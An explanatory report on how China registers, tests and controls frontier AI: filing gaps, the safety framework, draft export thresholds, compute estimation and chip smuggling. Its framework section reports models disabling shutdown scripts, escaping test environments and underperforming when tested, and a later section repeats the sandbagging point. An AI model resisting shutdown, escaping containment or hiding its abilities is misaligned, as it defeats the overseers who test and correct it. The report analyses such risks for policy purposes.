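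The exemption makes sense for a university experiment, but it also covers the most capable models. A laboratory could spend months training a model that finds flaws in other people's software, then use it to attack them or to speed up its own AI research, without ever having to tell the CAC that the model exists. An attack would break other laws, but officials would get no warning from the filing system.

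Products for foreign users are largely exempt too. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* found that the draft rules on human-like services also left out internal use and overseas users. The final version likewise applies only to services for the public in China. Bit Wise suggests that some companies may launch abroad while they wait for approval at home.

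Even developers that register models do not register every one they release. Sheehan says that DeepSeek and Alibaba have registered far fewer models than they have published on GitHub and Hugging Face, two websites for sharing code and models. Companies apparently don't have to repeat the full set of tests for each new version, so an update could be much more capable than the model officials tested.

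Officials learn little about the computing power behind the models they do test. None of the documents that Bit Wise lists is about the number of chips, the data centre or the length of the training run. Xiamen's reports on chips leave out filing numbers, but officials could still match the reports to filings by company name. A developer that had rented thousands of chips for months without filing anything new would then stand out. But the CAC holds the filings while other agencies collect the computing data, and no public evidence shows that the agencies compare the two.

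One newer set of rules does reach research inside laboratories. The ethics review measures of March 2026 apply to universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies engaged in AI research and development in China, whether or not they release anything. Han Kun explains that institutions should set up an ethics committee, register it on a national platform and report every year. Outside experts must also review three kinds of high-risk work:

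- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's emotions or health
- models able to steer public opinion
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for safety-sensitive settings

An AI agent that carries out cyberattacks might fall into the last group, but a powerful general-purpose model might fit none of them. The institution proposing the work also conducts the first review, through its own committee. These measures could give Beijing some information about unreleased models, but much of it would depend on what developers chose to report.

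### The Safety Governance Framework

Official guidance has moved towards addressing severe risks much faster than the filing rules have. TC260 published the first AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024, and SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) reproduces it in English. It covered flaws in AI systems and dangers in how people use them. Version 2.0 followed a year later and added wider effects, such as those on employment. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) interpreted Version 2.0 as a sign of growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about humans losing control of AI.

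TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) appeared on 14 September 2026. TC260 wrote it under the CAC's guidance with help from research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that its development could move beyond human control. It describes models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems. It also calls for work on shared principles for dealing with catastrophic risks.

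The framework includes advice for people who are still developing a model, a stage that the filing rules largely do not cover. It grades risks by how people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is, but does not use computing power as a warning sign. Its discussion of computing power is mostly about security, such as the risk that flaws or backdoors in chips and scheduling platforms could let attackers steal a model or hijack its training.

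The framework is voluntary, but Wen Yuheng, a specialist in AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise companies. A Chinese text of the same interview, 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), adds that version 3.0 spells out prohibited conduct for people who download and use open-source models. A regulator would need another rule to punish anyone who ignored those prohibitions.

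Voluntary standards can become nearly compulsory in China. The national standard on generative AI is formally only a recommendation, but regulators often use such standards to decide whether a company has complied with the law. In July 2026, TC260 published a draft standard that would sort AI applications into five security levels by the likelihood and severity of harm. According to China Briefing, the draft could later become the basis for stricter filing or licensing of the riskiest applications. Comments are open until September 2027, so any such rules are some way off.

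In July 2026 one of MIIT's research centres began recruiting companies and experts to build its own safety benchmark for generative AI (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The benchmark will measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, partly through attempts to trick models into breaking their own rules. None of these six areas is about whether a model could carry out a cyberattack or help someone build a biological weapon. The benchmark covers 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as TC260's 2024 guidance, so it probably tests for much the same things.

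### Filing as a release gate

The filing system could still become a way to hold back dangerous models. In *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*, the independent researcher Hogue-Spears argues that Beijing would need to add very little to it. The title refers to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, whose hacking ability alarmed the American government in 2026. Washington had to improvise, and in June it barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models for 18 days. China already has a procedure in which the government specifies the evidence it wants and a company releases its product only after providing it.

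Under Hogue-Spears's proposal, companies would also have to disclose advanced cyber and autonomous abilities, control changes more tightly after retraining a model or connecting it to new tools, and accept limits on who may use it. Government agencies and trusted institutions would get access to a dangerous model first. Other customers would use it over a monitored connection, and the public might later get a weaker version. These changes would require new standards for what triggers a review and what developers must submit, but no new law.

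Sheehan also expects the CAC to add cyber tests to its existing tests, and the order to MiniMax is an early sign of this. Chinese developers know whom to contact before a release, but Xu could not say which American agency would have to give permission.

So far, though, the government has not used registration this way. A separate article in the same newsletter, also titled *China's Mythos Moment*, finds no sign that the government checks new models for dangerous cyber or biological abilities. Two powerful open models, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, came out in mid-2026 without visible scrutiny, though outsiders cannot confirm whether officials discussed them privately with the companies. In the article, Jordan Schneider gives a 65% chance that a Chinese model as capable as Mythos would get a staged release, starting with ministries and trusted companies, while Irene Zhang thinks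 the state would most likely keep it secret.

Testing for dangerous abilities is also harder than testing for forbidden content. An official can read an answer about politics and judge it immediately, but finding out whether a model can break into a bank's network takes specialists, time and a realistic copy of the network. The CAC has traditionally tested models through ordinary accounts and programming interfaces, without receiving their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). That may not be enough if a model hides its abilities during tests, as some do, according to version 3.0 of the framework.

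Timing matters most for open models because anyone can copy published weights and no regulator can take them back, so officials would have to find any danger before release. Registration also has no effect until a developer wants to release a model. By then, the developer may have been using the model for months, and a thief could already have copied it.

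## Could China run its own compute threshold?

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed an export rule that would require a company to get a licence before transferring a large model's core technology abroad if training the model took 10^26 FLOP or more. The rule would not restrict training itself, so a developer could reach that figure in China without telling either ministry. To apply a threshold to training, Beijing would have to put a new legal duty on developers and obtain records that data centres don't send it today. If officials knew how many chips a training run used and its dates, they could already tell whether many large runs had reached a threshold, though some would be too close to call. A compute threshold is less certain to identify the dangerous models, because developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of compute.

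### Announcement No. 48

Announcement No. 48 of the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology (2026) would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Twenty-three are in AI and cover large models, AI agents, computing clusters and information processing. The rest are in biomedicine and solar power. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said the ministries intended to ban exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26.

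The limits for large models are in an annex. Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, reports that the draft would restrict exports of a model's core technology if the model meets any one of three tests:

- training it took at least 10^26 FLOP
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world

Core technology presumably means the weights above all, since nobody can run a model without them. The draft would also restrict models trained on data that the state classes as "important" and ban exports of models trained on "core" data, a more sensitive class.

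The compute and parameter tests cover different models. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their parameters on each piece of text. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters but uses about 16 billion at a time when it writes, according to Dolphin Research, a Chinese publisher of investment analysis. Only the parameters in use add to training compute. An equally sparse model with 2 trillion parameters would use about 58 billion at a time and would need nearly 290 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP. A 400-billion-parameter model that used all its parameters would need about 42 trillion. The parameter test would therefore restrict some models whose training took far less than 10^26 FLOP.

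Several Chinese models already have more than 2 trillion parameters. Beijing News puts Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 at 2.4 trillion, and Rong also lists Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 as above 2 trillion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but Rong counts it among the world's top ten, so the ranking test would cover it if DeepSeek had not already published its weights.

The announcement exempts technology that has entered the public domain, for example through open-source release or an academic paper. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so Baidu could not use this exemption. A company that wants to publish a new model would still be exporting technology, but the spokesperson said that open-sourcing would qualify for an automatic licence, approved almost as soon as the company declares the export. A developer could therefore train a model with ten times the threshold amount of compute, declare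 the export, and put the weights online for anyone to download. That would be a very large gap in a rule meant to keep dangerous models from spreading.

Analysts disagree about what the draft means for open models that are also sold through foreign companies. Dolphin Research thinks the parameter test directly affects Moonshot's distribution of Kimi K3 through Amazon's cloud. Rong expects the open version of K3 to face no real restriction. The ministries' text supports Rong's view on the published weights. But a contract under which a foreign cloud company shares revenue with Moonshot might still count as licensing Chinese technology for use abroad, and the final rules would have to settle that.

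Computing clusters appear only among the restricted technologies, according to Rong. A company would need a licence to export the listed cluster technology, but the spokesperson said that Chinese companies would get the licence automatically if they were building and running their own computing centres abroad or having chips made at foreign factories. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft also covers ways of designing AI chips in stacked layers. These controls apply to know-how that leaves the country, so they do not limit the size of a cluster in Inner Mongolia or require its owner to report what it trains.

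### The duty to register

Companies don't yet need a licence to export the listed technologies, but since the day of the announcement they have had to register each transaction in the commerce ministry's online system before exporting. This requirement also covers exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October, and it lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add other cases by notice.

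The company reports the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected value. The announcement does not list training compute among the main items. In practice, the exporter has to work out for itself whether its model took more than 10^26 FLOP, and officials would see the result only if they asked.

Leonhard Xu, a consultant at Sinolytics in Berlin, said the registration requirement took effect immediately, even for exports under way, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). Ting Peng, a trade lawyer, said it covers investments and corporate deals as well as ordinary technology transfers. Rong connects the new controls with Meta's attempt to buy the company behind Manus, an AI agent developed in China. The company moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed that December to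 buy it for 2 to 2.5 billion dollars. The NDRC prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that the deal was off. Under the registration requirement, the commerce ministry should learn of a similar sale before it goes through.

Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reports that the commerce ministry led closed-door talks on controls, beginning in June, with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The October draft is a compromise, with strict-looking thresholds and generous exceptions.

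The public could comment until 15 November. Earlier revisions of the catalogue suggest that the final version may take between six months and a year. The ministries published one draft in December 2022 and the final text on 21 December 2023, according to Covington's *China Revises Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023). That revision cut the catalogue from 164 items to 134. Xinhua's *China solicits public opinion on adjustment of tech export ban catalog* (2025) reported a much smaller revision in January 2025, which became final on 15 July, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. If the present draft takes as long as these did, the licensing rules will arrive between about April and October 2027. Until then, the ministry will be compiling a list of who sends advanced AI abroad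 and to whom.

### Free to train, and free to sell access

Every event that triggers the duty to register involves a foreign party. A laboratory in Hangzhou could train a model with 10^27 FLOP and use it for its own research without registering anything. It could also sell the model's services worldwide. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but excludes access through programming interfaces. According to Rong, the draft also excludes apps, web pages, online software and light versions that run on a user's own device.

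The exclusion makes sense if Beijing's main worry is losing control of a valuable asset. A company that sells access keeps the weights on its own machines and can cut off a customer, but it cannot take back weights it has handed over. However, a foreign hacker with a paid account could still use nearly all of the model's capabilities. Washington took the opposite approach in June, when it required Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreigners its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order as the first to extend export controls to providing access as well as to the models themselves. The order applied to one company and named particular models, so nobody had to calculate their training compute.

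The Chinese draft could still help build a domestic threshold. Once licensing begins, officials reviewing doubtful applications will need to decide what counts as training, which records to request and how to check them. They could use the same skills to check models that never leave China, but no law lets them request the records for those models.

### Scholars' drafts and foreign laws

In August 2023 a group led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law on AI built around a negative list. Developers would need a permit before developing or offering any kind of AI on the list, and would only have to make a filing for other kinds. Because it requires a permit before development, this proposal would reach further into training than any other Chinese proposal. The list would be based on how important the technology was and how much harm it could do, and the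 draft gave no compute figure.

A rival draft from March 2024, led by scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law, came closer to a compute threshold, though neither draft is law. It proposed extra duties for "critical" AI, which included foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters or use, and it left the government to set that level.

| Rule | Line | What it applies to | Status |
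|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement No. 48 | 10^26 FLOP, 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten rank | Transfers of a model's core technology out of China | Draft, with registration already compulsory |
| Model AI law, 2023 | No figure; a negative list | Developing or offering listed kinds of AI in China | Scholars' proposal |
| Scholars' draft AI law, 2024 | A level of computing power, parameters or use, not yet set | "Critical" AI in China | Scholars' proposal |
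| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | General-purpose models on the EU market | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Developers that have trained such a model or started to | In force |
| US AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | 10^26 operations | Exports of unpublished model weights | Dropped before it took effect |

The Chinese draft most closely resembles the American AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 to control exports of chips and model weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. Both rules treat a model as a strategic good, use the same 10^26 threshold, and have similar exemptions that let a company avoid control by publishing its model's weights.

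The EU's law regulates models according to the risks they pose. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. The developer then has to test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing it. The compute used for later refinement and for generating artificial training data counts toward the total, though a developer might otherwise leave it out.

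California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold ten times higher but applies it earlier, once a developer has begun training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations, including later refinement. These developers must report critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover models used only internally, which China's filing rules leave out.

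### A run that appears to cross the line

An official who wanted to apply the 10^26 line would start with the hardware. Suppose a developer uses 20,000 chips for 90 days, each with a peak speed of 8 × 10^14 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, roughly that of Huawei's Ascend 910C. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, so at full speed the chips would do:

**20,000 × 8 × 10^14 × 7.776 × 10^6 = 1.24 × 10^26 FLOP**

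The data centre reports a GPU utilisation of 85%. Multiplying by that figure gives 1.06 × 10^26, just over the threshold. But the developer's engineers measure a model FLOP utilisation of 35%, which gives 4.4 × 10^25, less than half the threshold.

Both percentages can be right, because GPU utilisation includes time that chips spend waiting for data. Only model FLOP utilisation belongs in the formula, and the monitoring systems described earlier don't collect it.

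In this case a careful official could avoid the mistake without more data. The run could have reached 10^26 only if the chips had delivered more than 80% of their peak performance, and developers typically get between 20% and 60%. That range puts the total between 2.5 and 7.5 × 10^25, which is below the Chinese and Californian thresholds and above the European one.

Somewhat larger runs are harder to classify. With the same chips and the same 90 days, a run on fewer than about 27,000 chips would stay below 10^26 even at 60% utilisation, and a run on more than about 80,000 would exceed it even at 20%. Between those sizes, the hardware alone isn't enough to determine whether a run crossed the threshold. Zhengzhou's 60,000-chip cluster would be in the middle of that range if its chips were this fast.

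The usual range of utilisation may also be a poor guide to Chinese chips. DeepSeek plans to train its next leading model on Huawei chips. Dolphin Research expects the main difficulties to be time lost to communication and fault recovery once more than ten thousand chips work together. If so, utilisation could be well below what developers get from Nvidia's chips, and an official who assumed 40% would overestimate the total compute.

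Precision can cause a larger error than either. Huawei advertises its Ascend 960 system, which links up to 4,096 chips, at 8 EFLOPS with 8-bit numbers and 16 EFLOPS with 4-bit numbers, Beijing News reports. An official who used the higher speed for a training run that used 8-bit numbers would double the compute estimate. The formula works only if the peak speed is for the precision the developer used in training.

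### Records that would settle it

The best way to check the hardware estimate is to multiply the model's parameters by its training tokens and by six, as before. If the developer in the example trained a model with 300 billion active parameters on 24 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × 3 × 10^11 × 2.4 × 10^13, or 4.3 × 10^25. That agrees with the estimate at 35%. The higher estimate would be right only if the developer had used about 59 trillion tokens.

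The developer supplies both numbers, so officials would want evidence that is hard to fake. The size of the saved model shows its total parameters, and its design files show how many it uses at once. Officials could check the token count against the training log, where the software normally records progress every few seconds or minutes. Training on 24 trillion tokens in 90 days means processing about 3.1 million a second, while 59 trillion in the same time would require about 7.6 million. To support a false total, a developer would have to alter the whole log and keep it consistent with the copies of the model saved at different stages of training.

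Job records from the data centre would also show which chips worked on which task and when, so officials could leave out chips that were idle, under repair or running somebody else's experiments. If the main run used only 18,000 of the 20,000 chips and lost ten days to faults, the total at 35% falls from 4.4 to 3.5 × 10^25. Officials could also use the records to check whether the developer had carried on training the same model elsewhere in the building.

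The chips' built-in counters could provide a third source, but an operator might be able to alter them, so they would work best as a check on the log. If the counters, the log and the model's dimensions all gave about 4.4 × 10^25 operations, an official could be fairly confident that the run was below the threshold.

None of this requires new technology. Developers already keep most of these records because they need them to find faults and plan the next run. The commerce ministry could ask for them as part of a licence application under the new catalogue. For a model that stays in China, some ministry would first need the power to demand the records.

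The rule would also have to define what counts as a single training run. A developer might train a base model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP, then spend another 4 × 10^25 on teaching it to reason and use tools. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP is above the threshold, but each stage alone is below it. California's law adds the stages together. If China's final catalogue does not, companies will be able to easily avoid the compute test, though not the other two tests.

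### Does the number still mean much?

A fixed compute threshold misses any dangerous model trained with less compute than the threshold, even if the regulator measures compute perfectly. Chinese developers have a strong reason to use less compute, because they have fewer and slower chips than American developers. This may be one reason the ministries added tests for parameters and rank, though the spokesperson didn't mention it.

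Developers everywhere also need less compute each year to reach the same result. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two, and would fall below even the EU's threshold after about 15 months. The pace may change, but any steady improvement will make a fixed threshold less useful over time.

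Distillation speeds this up for everyone behind the leaders. A developer has a strong model produce large amounts of text, then trains a smaller model to imitate it. Suppose a model with 300 billion active parameters generates a trillion tokens of worked solutions. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so generating the solutions takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a smaller model with 30 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including those solutions, takes another 1.8 × 10^24. Even if a regulator counted both, the total would be 2.4 × 10^24, about a quarter of the EU's threshold. The smaller model won't match the larger one at everything, but it could come close in a narrow field such as finding flaws in software.

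Developers can also spread a run over several sites. If the 20,000 chips in the example were split equally among five data centres, each centre would account for only 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The model's total would still be over the EU's line, but an official checking one centre at a time would find each one below it. Chips in a training run normally exchange data so often that putting them far apart slows training badly. *DiLoCo* (2023), a Google DeepMind paper, showed one way around this. Eight groups of chips trained copies of a small language model separately and combined their results only occasionally. They communicated 500 times less than in ordinary training, and the model performed just as well. Leading models are thousands of times larger, so this result doesn't show that a developer could train one this way without losing efficiency.

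Training compute also leaves out the computing power used to answer queries and to run experiments that lead to better algorithms. A laboratory may need many chips for both, even if its final training run is modest. The total computing power a laboratory controls is therefore a better measure of its strength than the size of a single run.

### Lowering the line

The simplest fix is to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. To keep catching models of the same ability, a threshold of 10^26 in late 2026 would have to fall to about 2.8 × 10^24 by late 2028. At 35% utilisation, a training run at the lower threshold would take about 1,300 of the example's chips for 90 days, compared with 46,000 for a run of 10^26. At DataCanvas's price for computing time, the smaller run would cost around 130 million yuan, roughly what the city of Hohhot sets aside for computing and AI each year. Officials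 would have to follow many more developers, including universities and start-ups, and most of the runs they examined would be harmless.

The threshold in the export catalogue, by contrast, is likely to rise. The commerce ministry's spokesperson promised to adjust the catalogue as technology develops by removing items that are no longer advanced. That suits an export control, since restricting what competitors already have achieves little. A safety threshold needs to keep covering such models, because one that can help build a weapon stays just as dangerous after ten other companies have caught up. If Beijing copied the 10^26 figure into a law on training, it would need to adjust the two thresholds separately, lowering the domestic one while the export one rose.

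### Counting clusters instead of runs

Another fix is to impose duties on anyone who controls a large cluster, whatever they train on it. The Biden administration tried this in October 2023 with an order that required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster built with the chips in the worked example would reach that threshold at 125,000 chips. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

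China could choose a much lower threshold. A cluster of 10,000 such chips at 35% utilisation would take more than 13 months to reach 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold of 10,000 chips would cover every site that could reach that total within a year. The country had only 42 clusters of that size at the end of 2025. MIIT's register and the 2025 survey should already show where most of them are, and officials could apply the rule without estimating utilisation.

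The number is growing quickly. MIIT's five-year plan calls for the orderly construction of clusters of 10,000 chips and of 100,000 or more, along with more automated monitoring. Wang Tao, one of Huawei's rotating chairs, told a company conference in September that 100,000 chips had become standard for training the best models with 10 trillion parameters. A month later, the builders of China's first 100,000-chip cluster made entirely with Chinese technology presented it at a conference in Shenzhen, according to Huaxia Times's *我国首个十万卡AI超集群亮相国产超集群能装一个宇宙* (2026). If its chips were as fast as those in the example, the cluster could reach 10^26 FLOP in 41 days.

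That machine's publicised uses are scientific, such as simulating a brain, but a threshold based on size would treat it like a cluster at ByteDance. Officials could deal with this by asking the owner for a short account of each large job and inspecting only those that look like AI training. A developer could also spread its chips over several smaller sites, so the rule would have to count all the chips a company owns or rents. Xiamen can do that for customers within the city using their identity codes, but no public evidence shows that Beijing can do it nationally.

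### Testing what models can do

The most direct fix is to regulate models by their abilities, which the October draft already does in part. Regardless of model size, it would ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious code and keeps changing it, and restrict exports of AI-assisted tools for finding vulnerabilities.

For agents, the draft has numerical tests of performance. Rong lists three, and an agent's technology would be restricted if it met any of them:

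| Ability | Level at which the restriction would apply |
|---|---|
| Planning | Breaks a task into a chain of 20 or more steps with at least 80% accuracy, and completes at least 90% of the steps |
| Teamwork | At least 60 agents work at once, agree at least 85% of the time and take no more than twice as long as one agent |
| Using tools | Chooses among 200 or more outside tools with at least 90% accuracy, and succeeds at least 90% of the time when combining three or more |

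Whether a model reaches these figures depends on the tasks used to test it. An agent that plans a 20-step holiday booking correctly nine times out of ten might fail at every 20-step attempt to hack into a bank. Developers could stay below the limits by choosing hard tasks, so officials would need a standard set and would have to replace it as models improved. The tests also measure general competence, so an excellent office assistant would reach the limits, while a specialised model that designs toxins without using tools or planning would not.

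The top-ten test for large models adjusts to progress, which a fixed FLOP threshold can't do, but it measures a model's rank rather than its danger. Once ten better models appear, the test no longer covers a model even though it is as capable as before. In a year, the eleventh-ranked model may be more capable than today's leader. Ranking also requires testing, so nobody outside the laboratory can rank a model that its developer has kept secret.

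Secrecy is a problem for all capability tests. So is timing, because nobody can measure a model's abilities until it has been at least partly trained. Some models also deliberately perform worse when they detect a test. Compute has the advantage that developers must plan for it months ahead, when they reserve the chips.

For that reason, a workable Chinese system would probably use compute to decide which developers to question and test results to decide what action to take. MIIT could require a company to notify it before using more than 10,000 chips on one model, and testers could examine the model during and after training, whether or not the company planned to release it. A low threshold would do less harm in such a system, because developers that crossed it would at first have to give officials only a notice and some test results. The permit system in the 2023 model law would be strong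 enough to support this, and a notification requirement alone would need much weaker powers.

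## Where does the state's reach fail?

Beijing's registers currently don't cover computing power abroad, where Chinese companies can probably use the equivalent of about a million H100s. A duty to report large training runs would achieve little if developers could avoid it by training there. Within China, the state can find almost any cluster large enough to train a leading model, although smuggling, military secrecy and false reports from local governments leave gaps in its records.

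### The ban on cryptocurrency mining

China has tried once before to remove a whole class of computing from its territory. Bitcoin miners use specialised chips to make enormous numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle, and the network pays whoever solves it first. In April 2021 about 46% of the world's Bitcoin computing power was in China, according to TechSpot. On 21 May a State Council committee on financial stability called for a crackdown on mining and trading.

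Provincial governments carried out the crackdown on cryptocurrency mining, mostly by cutting off electricity. Inner Mongolia, which was missing its energy targets, had already told mines to close by the end of April, and in May it opened a hotline for reporting any that remained. In June, Sichuan gave power companies two days to disconnect 26 suspected mines. In September, the NDRC and other central agencies banned new mines nationwide and told provinces to phase out existing ones. Inspectors then turned to miners using public electricity and equipment. In Jiangsu, the communications administration searched network traffic for signs of mining and traced some of the mining to universities and government bodies.

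| Date | China's share of Bitcoin mining |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | About 46% |
| July and August 2021 | Close to zero |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |
| October 2025 | About 14% |

The figures for July 2021 to January 2022 come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). The ban doesn't explain the whole decline, because China's share was already falling sharply before the June crackdown (Rauchs, *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*, 2021).

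Both the collapse and the return look more dramatic in these data than they were. The Cambridge researchers relied on mining pools, groups of miners who share their work and rewards, to report where their members' connections came from. A miner in Sichuan could use a virtual private network to appear to be in Germany. The researchers doubt that anyone could have built enough hidden sites in a month to house a fifth of the world's mining. They think many miners never stopped, but disguised their location until they felt safer. Still, many machines did shut down. The network's total speed, which analysts can estimate without location data, fell from more than 190 exahashes (billions of billions of guesses) per second before the ban to 57 on 27 June.

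Mining in China then grew again. The Cambridge figures imply an increase from 30 exahashes per second in September to about 40 in January, with miners using off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites. Boorghani's *China Regains 14 % of Global Bitcoin Mining Share in Surprise Revival* summarises a Reuters report that cited an industry index for the October 2025 figure. The ban was still in force, but enforcement was weak and surplus data centres were helping the revival. Some of the idle capacity that local governments had built for other purposes may therefore have gone to mining, which the central government prohibits.

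### How AI data centres differ from mines

A cryptocurrency mine is easy to split up because its machines hardly need to communicate. An owner can put ten in a barn and a hundred beside a small dam without losing income. A large AI training run normally needs thousands of closely linked chips in one place, and a site that size is hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) used satellite images, among other evidence, to estimate that one Huawei site in Inner Mongolia draws 170 megawatts for its computing equipment and has computing power equal to 81,000 H100s. Chinese officials with access to the electricity meters can make better estimates than researchers abroad.

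AI companies also have more to lose than cryptocurrency miners. A miner sells to an anonymous network, but a cloud company needs telecoms licences, connections from state-owned carriers and customers who know who it is. Its engineers and managers live in China, and an order from a ministry could end its business.

In other ways, AI computing is harder to police than Bitcoin mining. Every Bitcoin mine in China is illegal, so an inspector only has to find one to prove a violation. AI data centers are legal and usually welcome, so an inspector would have to work out which computing jobs broke a rule. The 2021 mining ban also suited Beijing's energy and financial policies, while a limit on AI training would conflict with its plan to more than quadruple AI computing capacity by 2030. Local officials risked little by disconnecting a mine, but shutting down an AI data center would mean closing a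 project that their superiors had asked them to attract.

### Smuggled chips

Smugglers have brought enough restricted Nvidia chips into China to affect any count of the country's computing power. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the chips smuggled by the end of 2025 had the same combined peak speed as 660,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

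Epoch AI estimated the number of AI chips smuggled into China in two ways. On the export side, it added up chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legitimate supply chains, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false accusations, chips that never reached China, and undetected smuggling, and got a median of 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the likely number of dealers by the likely volume each one sold, added chips that buyers had obtained without a dealer, and got 700,000. The agreement between the two estimates adds only limited support, because both depend on guesses about what investigators missed.

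Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged diversions. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others over the alleged diversion of servers to China through a company in South-east Asia. That company had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers. None of the three people charged had been convicted by November. The second case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported about 50,000 more Nvidia chips than Nvidia could find at its sites. Megaspeed denies diverting any chips.

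ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a lower figure, 452,000 H100-equivalents, mainly because it assumes that fewer of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newest generation, Blackwell. These totals stop at the end of 2025, but the trade evidently continued in 2026. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that in August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, in connection with 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reports that by November, dealers in China were stockpiling restricted chips because they feared an American crackdown. The first legal H200s to arrive that summer were few by comparison, with ByteDance and Tencent receiving 10,000 each, according to Moon (2026), in *China reportedly allows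 ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*.

Smuggling these chips into China breaks American law, but selling them inside China is legal, Epoch AI notes. Chinese customs had long done little to stop chip imports if the importer paid duty, according to the Financial Times' *China launches customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips*. Trade statistics fit that description. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the difference is mostly smuggling, the smugglers hid the goods from Malaysia and declared them to China. Beijing may therefore have better records of smuggled chips than Washington.

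In the autumn of 2025, Chinese customs teams began strict checks at major ports. They first looked for the weaker chips that Nvidia made for China, because Beijing wanted companies to buy Chinese ones, and later extended the checks to all advanced chips. Some officials also searched old import declarations for false statements. As a result, smugglers may now be hiding from both the Chinese and US governments. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* describes a scheme in which people installed servers in a country where the chips were permitted, took them apart and shipped the parts to China. Server parts are harder for customs officers to recognise than a complete machine.

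Customs records also don't show where a chip goes next. In 2024, journalists found dozens of dealers in China. Some sold a few chips at a time, and one described an order for 2,000. A buyer of smuggled or second-hand chips has good reason to leave them off government forms, since a leak could bring American sanctions.

A rough comparison suggests that official figures cover most of the AI computing power inside China. ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside the country is about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 1.4 million without smuggled chips. The National Data Administration's total for the end of 2025 is 1,590 EFLOPS, which equals the speed of about 1.6 million H100s. The official total may include some smuggled chips, but also old hardware that ChinaTalk left out or capacity that local governments exaggerated.

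### Computing abroad

The largest gap in China's registers is the computing power that Chinese companies use legally in foreign data centres. ChinaTalk estimates that they can use about a million H100-equivalents there, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. The central figure is higher than its estimate for all the chips that Chinese companies had designed and made by then. The foreign total is also the least certain part of the count, because cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers.

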